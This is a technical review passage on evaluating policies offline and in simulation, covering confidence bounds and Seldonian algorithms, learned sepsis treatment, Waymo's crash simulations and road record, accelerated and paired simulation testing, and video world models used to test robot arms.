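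A bad model combined with large weights can still produce useless estimates. In one of Mandyam and colleagues' tests, on hospital records, the true value was 0.746 and the doubly robust interval was about 8 × 10²¹ wide. Normalizing the weights keeps the estimates in a sensible range, but Gottesman and colleagues found that some of their model's upward bias carried over into the normalized estimates.

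### Confidence bounds and the marketing test

Before deciding whether to release a candidate, a company needs to know how badly the candidate could plausibly perform. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average result. Standard bounds are far too loose here because they depend on the largest weighted result that could occur. In one test with a simulated car climbing a hill, that maximum was about 2.5 billion, although the largest weighted result in 100,000 records was 316. A standard method gave a lower bound of −5.8 million, even though the true average had to lie between 0 and 1.

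Their solution is to cap every weighted result at some value c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the real one. With probability at least 1 − δ:

true average ≥ Ȳ − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V × ln(2/δ) / n)

Here Ȳ and V are the mean and variance of the capped results. A low cap reduces both deductions but also reduces Ȳ. The method uses a twentieth of the records to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound, because the formula is valid only if c was fixed beforehand. In the car test, the bound rose to 0.154, not far below the uncapped average of 0.191.

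With 1,000 records in the ten-choice example, the 95 percent lower bound on the recovery rate is typically about −3.1 without a cap and 0.17 with a cap of 10. The true rate is 1, so both bounds are valid, but even the better one is nearly useless.

Advertising is more promising because websites have so many visitors. Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from the data of a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The old policy produced about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 advertisements, and the candidate produced 0.086, or 12 percent more. With 2 million simulated visitors under the old policy, the 95 percent lower bound for the candidate was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million it was 0.0803. Running the candidate in the same simulator confirmed both bounds. This tested the statistics, but not whether real visitors would behave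 like the simulated ones.

Analysts often use approximate bounds because strict ones are usually too pessimistic, as Jiang and Li point out. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the choices made at Adobe, which sells marketing software, and compares three kinds of 95 percent bound on artificial data that resembled weighted results. The strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than it needed to be. The second bound was based on the t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, and its error rate approached the permitted 5 percent as the sample grew. The third was a bootstrap bound, which resamples the records to see how much the estimate varies, and its error rate stayed near 5 percent throughout. Theocharous and colleagues call the last two "semi-safe" because their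 error rates can exceed the stated limit.

They also show that the choice of metric can reverse a comparison between policies. An advertisement that pushes for an immediate sale may get more clicks per visit but fewer clicks per visitor, because it drives people away. Relying on a bound on clicks per visit, even a valid one, would then lead to choosing the wrong policy.

### Seldonian algorithms

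Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a safety test into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted error rate, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

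Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from it. The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test, and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. It returns the candidate if that bound is zero or lower, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The split guards against the kind of overfitting that inflates backtests.

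The researchers tried this on a program that calculates insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, so they defined g as the increase in low blood sugar compared with the old policy. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. All the patients were simulated, and the researchers say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

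With δ at 0.05, the guarantee means that if the whole procedure were repeated on many sets of data, it would release an unacceptable policy for at most 5 percent of them. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of patients are safe. In the insulin test g is an average, so a policy that helps most people a little and harms a few badly could pass. Chandak and colleagues' bound on the variance, which uses importance weights for both the results and their squares, would partly address this problem. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that the user didn't think of.

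The guarantee may not hold if there are hidden causes, if the probabilities for the old policy are wrong, or if the patient population changes after release. It may also fail if the bound relies on approximations. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian", including their own insulin algorithm.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed running a safety test repeatedly to find a series of improvements, and stated that the total chance of error over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. If δ is 0.05, the limit reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The true chance of error may be lower, and would be 64 percent if the rounds were independent.

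The same problem affects the search-engine algorithm in Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*. The algorithm releases a new ranking policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's performance is at least as high as the upper bound on the current one's. They prove that at any given time it will avoid a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But it checks after every search, so the chance of a mistake at some point can exceed 2δ.

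### The dispute over learned sepsis treatment

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published a *Nature Medicine* paper on a sepsis treatment policy that an algorithm had learned from hospital records. Their off-policy estimates suggested that the policy would do better than doctors. The main critique comes partly from the same people, since Komorowski, Celi and their co-author Faisal also worked on Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 paper. That paper appeared a few months earlier and tested a different learned policy, so its results don't directly measure the published one, but they do show how little researchers can prove from such records.

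Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records included hardly any very sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm estimated that doing almost nothing might work better. The recommendations also changed when the researchers repeated the sorting of patients' measurements into groups from different random starting points. With 100 groups, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26 percent of treatments, and with 200 groups, on only 14 percent.

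The evaluation couldn't establish whether the learned policy was any good. The policy did better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimate, but the advantage disappeared under a weighted estimate that didn't use a model. The researchers also evaluated choosing treatments at random and never treating anybody. All the policies had fairly similar median estimates, and the estimates varied so much that it was hard to draw firm conclusions. Because the method couldn't reliably distinguish a treatment policy from no treatment, its estimates are poor evidence for releasing either.

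Estimates from logged decisions can be unreliable because the effective sample size is small. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a test set of 3,855 patients was equivalent to only a few dozen. The learned policy always picks a single treatment, so a patient counts only if the doctor made the same choice at every step. If doctors and the policy agreed 70 percent of the time at each of 13 steps, about 37 of the 3,855 patients would match throughout. With so few patients, a death rate of 21 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even a large apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

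If they agreed 95 percent of the time, nearly 2,000 patients would match. The 2019 guidelines therefore conclude that these methods are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. This limit matters because the candidate policies that differ most from current practice are the ones that most need testing before release.

A policy can also pass a sound evaluation and still be bad for patients. In the guidelines' example, an algorithm rewarded only for reaching a target blood pressure might do so by giving harmful doses of vasopressors. The guidelines also warn that a policy may not work at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if treatment standards change.

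### Adding synthetic patients

One response to the shortage of matching patients is to generate more of them. Mandyam and colleagues train a model on real records, have it produce synthetic ones under the candidate, and then correct for the model's errors. For a candidate's average value, their estimate is:

average synthetic result + average of (weighted real result − synthetic result from the same starting point)

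Like a doubly robust estimate, this method uses real records to correct the model. The researchers trained the model on half the records and calculated the correction from the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two estimates. They compared the widths of the method's 95 percent intervals with those from using real records alone and from simply pooling real and synthetic records.

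| Setting | Real records only | Pooled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated inventory | 1,930 | 55 (missed the true value) | 1,918 |
| Simulated sepsis | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| Simulated running robot | 281.9 | 151.9 (missed) | 281.8 |
| Hospital records of potassium treatment | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Pooling produced narrow intervals that never contained the true value, because it treated the model's errors as real data. The corrected intervals contained the true value in 96 to 98 percent of repeated trials, but the sepsis simulator was the only setting where they were much narrower than the intervals from real records. On the hospital records they were no narrower, and an interval 1.19 wide around a value of about 0.75 is too wide to be much help in choosing a treatment.

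*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) advises against deploying a policy when the records cover its actions poorly, at least until more data is available. If doctors never try the treatments in question, more records of their usual practice would add little. A randomized trial among treatments that doctors already consider reasonable would be more useful. It would supply records of each treatment, assigned at random with known probabilities, so no hidden cause could influence who received which.

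## Driverless cars: simulated collisions and the road record

Other people on the road brake, swerve or speed up in response to a driverless car, so a simulation of the car has to include them too. Serious crashes are rare. In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures someone about once every 5 million miles. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles of driving to show statistically how well a driverless system prevents fatal crashes. No company can drive that far to test each new version of its software.

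### From a recorded drive to a simulation

A test car records data from its cameras and other sensors, along with its own movements. Software then locates the road and tracks each nearby vehicle and pedestrian through the recording. For an open-loop test, developers give the candidate the sensor data from one moment, have it plan a path for the next few seconds, and score the plan against the record. The traditional score is the *displacement error*, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. A plan to merge left and a plan to merge right can have the same error even if one would hit a car in the next lane (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*).

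In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along its planned path and updates the scene, and the candidate then makes a new plan, often ten times a second. Engineers often simulate the other cars' reactions with a simple formula that speeds up or slows down each car according to the gap in front of it. The recording lacks views from places the test car never went, so engineers can rebuild the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, and draw it from a new position. Some newer simulators generate the images with a learned video model instead.

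Closed-loop tests take longer, but they show how small errors build up. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses very little in an open-loop test. Over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

### Which open-loop scores track closed-loop ones

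Wang and colleagues collected the published scores of driving systems that developers had tested on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is open-loop. It judges a single four-second plan while all the other cars follow their recorded paths. Its main score is:

PDM score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N scores the car on avoiding at-fault collisions, D on staying in the drivable area, T on keeping a safe time to collision, C on comfort and P on progress. Because N and D multiply everything else, an at-fault crash can reduce the score to zero. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test that runs each system over 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each mistake, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

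The two benchmarks ranked the eight systems with complete scores on both similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Displacement error was much less useful. Its correlation with the closed-loop score was −0.36 across seven systems. A negative correlation is expected because lower error is better, but one this weak could easily be due to chance.

Progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop results of any part of the PDM score, at 0.83, and collision avoidance had the lowest, at 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, a range too narrow to distinguish them well, so the low correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less. Eight systems are also too few for a precise comparison. A rough 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes 0.83.

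The SafeDrive system had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it fell from third in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data don't fit this explanation. Their closed-loop scores come from a version of Bench2Drive that leaves slow driving out of the main score, and SafeDrive made more progress in the open-loop test than either of the systems that overtook it.

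*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between the two kinds of test. The candidate first plans four seconds of driving from a real recording, and the test calculates where the car would end up. The candidate then plans again from a set of images, generated in advance, that show the scene from positions the car might have reached. Each of these second plans is scored, and those starting closer to the calculated position count for more. The final result is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the second scores. This tests whether a car can recover from a small error without the need for a full simulation.

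The evaluation covered 83 planners, the programs that choose a car's path. The method's scores explained about 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with about 70 percent for the best open-loop method, and it needed 13 plans per scene instead of 80. The planners had perfect information about the positions of other road users, so this comparison didn't test whether the drawn images were realistic enough. In a separate check, a planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real scenes and 61.0 on drawn versions of the same scenes, which suggests that the images were realistic enough.

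Open-loop scores that correlate well with closed-loop scores in one simulator may not do so in another. Aich and colleagues tested 82 driving models in CARLA, and the best of the existing open-loop scores correlated at only 0.61 with the closed-loop score. The PDM score correlated less well there than in the simulator its developers used. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors in situations where a model was uncertain. They also tried their method on small remote-controlled cars, with mixed results.

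In all three studies, the main closed-loop scores come from simulators. Cao and colleagues say they don't claim that their scores correlate with real vehicles' performance. Testing whether a simulated result holds on the road requires comparing it with real crashes, and Waymo has published the most material for that comparison.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Chandler

In 2021 Waymo simulated what its system would have done in real fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They left out crashes with missing records, roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and vehicles too different from a Waymo car, such as motorcycles and lorries. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the remaining 72 crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without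 knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why.

Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them the software replaced the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash. In the other 39 it replaced the *responder*, the driver who had to react.

Simply swapping the drivers would have made the software look too good. If the original driver was speeding and the software kept to the limit, the car might avoid the crash just by reaching the junction later. The researchers adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver would not try to avoid the crash. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

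Waymo's software avoided all 52 collisions when it took the role of the initiator. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. The other three were unchanged, and in each, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is weak evidence of special skill, because the human initiators had run red lights, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lanes, and software that follows the rules of the road would avoid most of these crashes. The responder result is more informative, but it covers only 39 cases, so the 95 percent interval for the share avoided runs from about 67 to 91 percent. That result also depends on details that can't be established from police reports. The researchers acknowledge that some collisions were avoided only narrowly and that slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome. The simulations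 also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view.

The study's most important limit is that it includes only crashes that human drivers had. If Waymo's software causes a kind of crash that human drivers don't, a simulation of human crashes won't show it. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of the system's effect on safety.

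### Comparison with an attentive human

The drivers in the Chandler study had all been in a fatal crash, so outperforming them is a fairly low bar. For its collision avoidance testing, Waymo uses a model of a human driver who is sober, awake and always watching the danger, a standard no real person meets all the time. The company calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

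The test situations come from crash records, dashcam videos and Waymo's own driving. Staff usually stage a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out of a crowd, on a closed track and record it. They then change the speeds and positions in simulation until the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo can run new software through thousands of these situations in a few hours.

Waymo says its software consistently matches or outperforms the attentive driver, including in situations that could cause serious injury, and avoided more of the Chandler crashes. These are demanding comparisons, but they show only how the car performs once it is in danger. To calculate a crash rate, Waymo would also need to know how often its cars get into each kind of danger, including danger they create themselves.

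### The road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on local streets. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they reflect only random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

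| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large, but the crash rates for human drivers need adjustment. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy areas have more crashes.

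An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the overall result. IIHS looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer that caused injury (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

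Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. It differs from the IIHS figure partly because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's adjustment for busy areas may also contribute, so the San Francisco figure is more sensitive to the choice of method than the overall one.

### Why the road record doesn't validate the simulator

The Chandler simulations and the road record point the same way, and they even agree roughly by type of crash.

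| Type of crash | Chandler simulations with no collision | Reduction in injury crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Front to rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage. Its results are also consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

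This is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because a much cruder one would have produced a similar table. A car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will have few intersection or single-vehicle crashes in almost any simulation. In every simulation, a car waiting at a light will be unable to avoid being hit from behind.

The two columns also cover crashes of different severity. The Chandler crashes were all fatal, while most of the injuries on the road were minor. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge its effect on deaths. At the national average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so even a record of no deaths would be barely distinguishable from average.

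The software also differs, since Scanlon and colleagues tested the version from February 2021, while the road record combines every version since the service began. More than four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later. The results could therefore agree even if the simulator overrated the 2021 software, because Waymo may have improved it since. The comparison groups differ as well. The simulation compares the software with people who crashed, and the road record compares it with average drivers. A proper test would use the simulator to forecast one version's crash rate before its release, then count that version's crashes on the road.

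Nearly all of this evidence comes from Waymo. The company has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but it publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS also relied on that mileage. Waymo has changed its methods, too. It introduced the adjustment for busy areas in October 2024 and stopped displaying police-reported crashes in June 2025, because Californian police records miss many minor ones (release notes, Waymo, 2025). The changes have reasonable explanations, and outsiders can download the data and check the calculations. Other robotaxi companies publish no mileage, so outsiders cannot work out their crash rates.

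Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because it could let them drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal when children are getting on or off. People on the road noticed the fault first. The school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and said some came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Driving past a bus doesn't add to a count of injury crashes unless the car hits a child, and simulations of past fatal crashes are unlikely to include it.

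### Accelerated testing

A simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. *Accelerated testing* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate with importance weights, the same method analysts use for logged treatment decisions.

Suppose that in real traffic another car cuts in dangerously close once in 100,000 encounters, and that the candidate crashes in a tenth of these cases. Its true crash rate is one in a million encounters. If the tester makes half of all simulated encounters dangerous cut-ins, these cut-ins are 50,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. A run of 1,000 encounters will produce about 50 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 50 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million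 encounters to be as precise.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the one being tested to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They report that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The correction depends on an accurate model of ordinary traffic. If close cut-ins really happen once in 10,000 encounters instead of once in 100,000, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, and running more simulations won't help. The tester also has to know which situations are dangerous. If none of the 500 ordinary encounters in the example ends in a crash, the crash rate in ordinary traffic could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three, or 6,000 times the estimate. Accelerated testing therefore gives precise estimates for the dangers the tester chose to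 sample but very little information about any others.

### Pairing simulated and real drives

Developers can also use a simulator to get more out of a limited number of real drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this by simulating the same situations that a car has met on the road. Let F be a measurement from a real drive, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G the same measurement from the simulated version. With n such pairs and k further drives that exist only in simulation, the estimate of the real average is:

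average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG over the k simulated drives

β sets how much weight the simulator gets. If the simulator always adds 2 metres to the distance, that error is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. The simulator can therefore be wrong on average and still be useful, provided that its results rise and fall with the real ones. Mandyam and colleagues use a similar method to correct synthetic patients.

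With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of F

Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated measurements. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 would cut the required number of real drives by 81 percent, but a correlation of 0.5 would cut it by only 25 percent.

Luo and colleagues tried two measurements on real drives, the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. The correlations were above 0.9 for both, and 0.995 for closest distance at intersections. With 781 extra simulated drives, 138 real drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given alone.

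The method saved far less when the simulator was poor. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and simulation hardly helped. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say the same precision without simulation would have taken 38 percent more real tests. However, the variance fell by only about 6 percent, because training the model used up some of the real tests.

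The correlation of 0.995 may also be hard to repeat with a new version of the driving software. The real and simulated drives used the same software, so the simulator was reconstructing drives that the software had already completed. A new version might behave differently, and its developers would need new road drives to check whether the correlation still held.

Sim2Val also estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues leave tail risks to future work. Closest distance suits the method because every drive produces a value. Crashes are rare, so a sample of 138 drives would probably contain none, leaving nothing to compare with the simulator's crashes.

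## Robot arms: tests inside a learned video simulator

Engineers write many of the rules in a driving simulator by hand. To simulate a robot arm this way, they would have to model every object the arm might touch, including soft ones like a cloth bag, and it can take months to make the simulated images match what the robot's cameras see. Some researchers therefore train a *world model*, which learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after each movement. This saves much of the manual work, but the simulator is then a machine-learning model too, and it can be wrong in ways its makers did not choose and may not notice.

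### How DeepMind's simulator works

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind turned Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, into a simulator for a robot with two arms. The team trained Veo 2 further on recordings of robots doing many tasks. The model takes the current camera images and the poses the policy commands next, and generates the frames that should follow. The robot has one camera above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as tiles of a single image, so an object hidden from one camera can still appear in another.

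A test starts with a real image from each camera and a written instruction for the policy. The policy commands about a second of movement, the world model generates what the cameras would show, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movement. This closed loop continues, with no further real images, until the video ends at eight seconds. A person then marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

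The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. The team ran the same combinations on real robots. Including later tests on altered scenes, it ran more than 1,600 real trials.

The simulator ranked the eight versions well, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. The team doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that the model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. An error like that could easily cause an attempt to fail when it would have worked on a real robot.

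The simulator also can't yet test a long household chore, because eight seconds is too short and the team regards consistent video of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

### Changing the scene

To test policies in unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to alter the overhead view, and a second version of Veo 2 generated the other three views. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real props.

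The simulator predicted that the toys would reduce the best policy's performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. Real trials supported this, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates and a mean maximum rank violation (the average size of the worst ordering mistakes) of 0.06. A perfect order would score zero, so the simulator must have misordered or tied at least one pair. If its only error was swapping two of the four conditions, their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

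The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which it knew from training. The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. The predictions were good for cloths and toys but less informative for unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly with those.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

A video simulator can also stage scenes too dangerous to set up with a real robot. DeepMind's team generated pairs of scenes and requests, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard the unsuitable ones. Each scene had to contain a hazard, and judging the danger had to require both the image and the request. Either the request also had to be ambiguous, for example about which of several bottles to pick up, or a person had to be within reach. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach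 on electronics, because a filter could reject those without running the policy.

In one simulated scene, someone told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

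Reproducing a failure once proves that it can happen, but doesn't show how often it will. The team searched for hazardous scenes, and nobody knows how often a real user will ask a robot to close a laptop with scissors on it. Accelerated driving tests also overrepresent danger, but testers can correct for that because they know how much more common each danger is in the simulation than in ordinary traffic. Robot testers have no comparable model of ordinary life around a household robot.

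The team also reports examples rather than counts, so even the share of predicted dangers that turned out to be real is unknown. A search that found nothing wouldn't show that a policy was safe, since the simulator might generate a harmless outcome where a real robot would hurt someone. Video doesn't show how hard a gripper presses, so someone has to judge separately how severe an injury would be.

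### Predicting failure from edited photographs

Earlier in 2025, another Google DeepMind project had tried to predict failures without simulating any movement. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited photographs of a robot's workspace to show twelve changes, including coloured lights, a different table height and a person standing nearby. They then measured how unfamiliar each edited image was to the policy. A policy converts an image into a list of numbers, and their program checks how far that list is from the lists for the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the image. The forecast is:

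predicted success rate = 1 − (flagged images / all edited images)

They set the threshold using ordinary photographs, so that the share flagged matched the policy's known failure rate of about 35 percent.

The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower the success rate much more than having a person stand nearby. On the real robot, the new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while the person made little difference. Over all twelve changes, the rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the predictions were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues say errors of this size are roughly what chance would produce with about 20 real trials per condition. But chance in 20 trials would cause an average error of about 9 points at most, which is close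 to the first policy's error but only about half the second's.

Even so, the ranking was useful. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts, and retrained the first policy on them. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under lighting and table colours that the new demonstrations didn't include.

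The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object. It also assumes that an unfamiliar scene leads to failure, which isn't always true. Replacing the edited photographs with real ones of the changed conditions didn't reduce the average error, although there were only a fifth as many real photographs. The assumption about unfamiliar scenes may therefore be a bigger problem than the quality of the edits.

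### Simulators that expect success

Unlike DeepMind's simulator, which was too pessimistic, several simulators from 2026 are too optimistic. World models learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding, so they tend to generate videos of success. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a video of a clean lift. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) found a strong correlation between simulated and real scores on all four of its tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three.

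This optimism inflates the scores of weak policies most, because they have more failures that the model can wrongly predict as successes. *ProWorld* (2026) gives formulas relating real success rates to predicted ones. Without recordings of failures in its training data, the model would score a policy with a real success rate of 10 percent at about 26 percent and one with a real rate of 90 percent at about 87 percent, shrinking the gap between them from 80 points to 61. Adding recordings of failures lowered the weak policy's predicted rate to about 19 percent, still nearly double the real rate.

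A model can become more pessimistic without becoming more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a model trained on altered versions of recorded movements, with every result labelled a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it was much worse at telling successes from failures than a model trained with correct labels.

Developers also cannot rely on a video looking stable. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic measures of video quality with people's judgements of whether each simulation matched the real outcome. Background steadiness correlated at −0.45 with those judgements, because a completely still video gets a high score even though it shows nothing the robot does. Measures of whether objects kept their appearance agreed with the judgements much better.

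### How much eight policies can prove

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive correlation, in *RoboWorld*. They tested eight policies that already had real-robot scores on RoboArena, a public leaderboard. They generated 4,186 videos of up to 30 seconds, starting from the first images of real trials, and a language model, GPT-4o, scored each video from 0 to 5. The correlation between these scores and the leaderboard was 0.989. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found average rank correlations of only 0.40 to 0.70 for three hand-built simulators, although it used different tasks and only five policies.

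The 0-to-5 score gives partial credit, unlike a success rate. A policy gets 3 points if the video breaks down just as the gripper touches the right object, which is often when objects dissolve or change shape. This sensibly avoids penalizing the policy for the simulator's mistakes, but when Jeon and colleagues used plain success rates instead, the correlation fell to 0.901. In a check of about 100 videos, GPT-4o also gave scores about one point higher than people did on average, and it sometimes reported success when hardly anything in the scene had changed.

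A correlation based on eight policies is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is to convert the correlation r into a quantity z that is roughly normally distributed:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here n is the number of policies. For r = 0.9 and n = 8, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.45. The 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.60 to 2.35, which converts back to a correlation between 0.53 and 0.98. The interval narrows slowly as n grows.

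| Policies tested | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With eight policies, the interval for the true correlation runs from 0.53 to 0.98. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a forecast based on the simulator will typically be off by about 4 points at a correlation of 0.98 and about 17 points at 0.53. An error of 17 points is hardly better than the 20 points expected from guessing the average for every policy.

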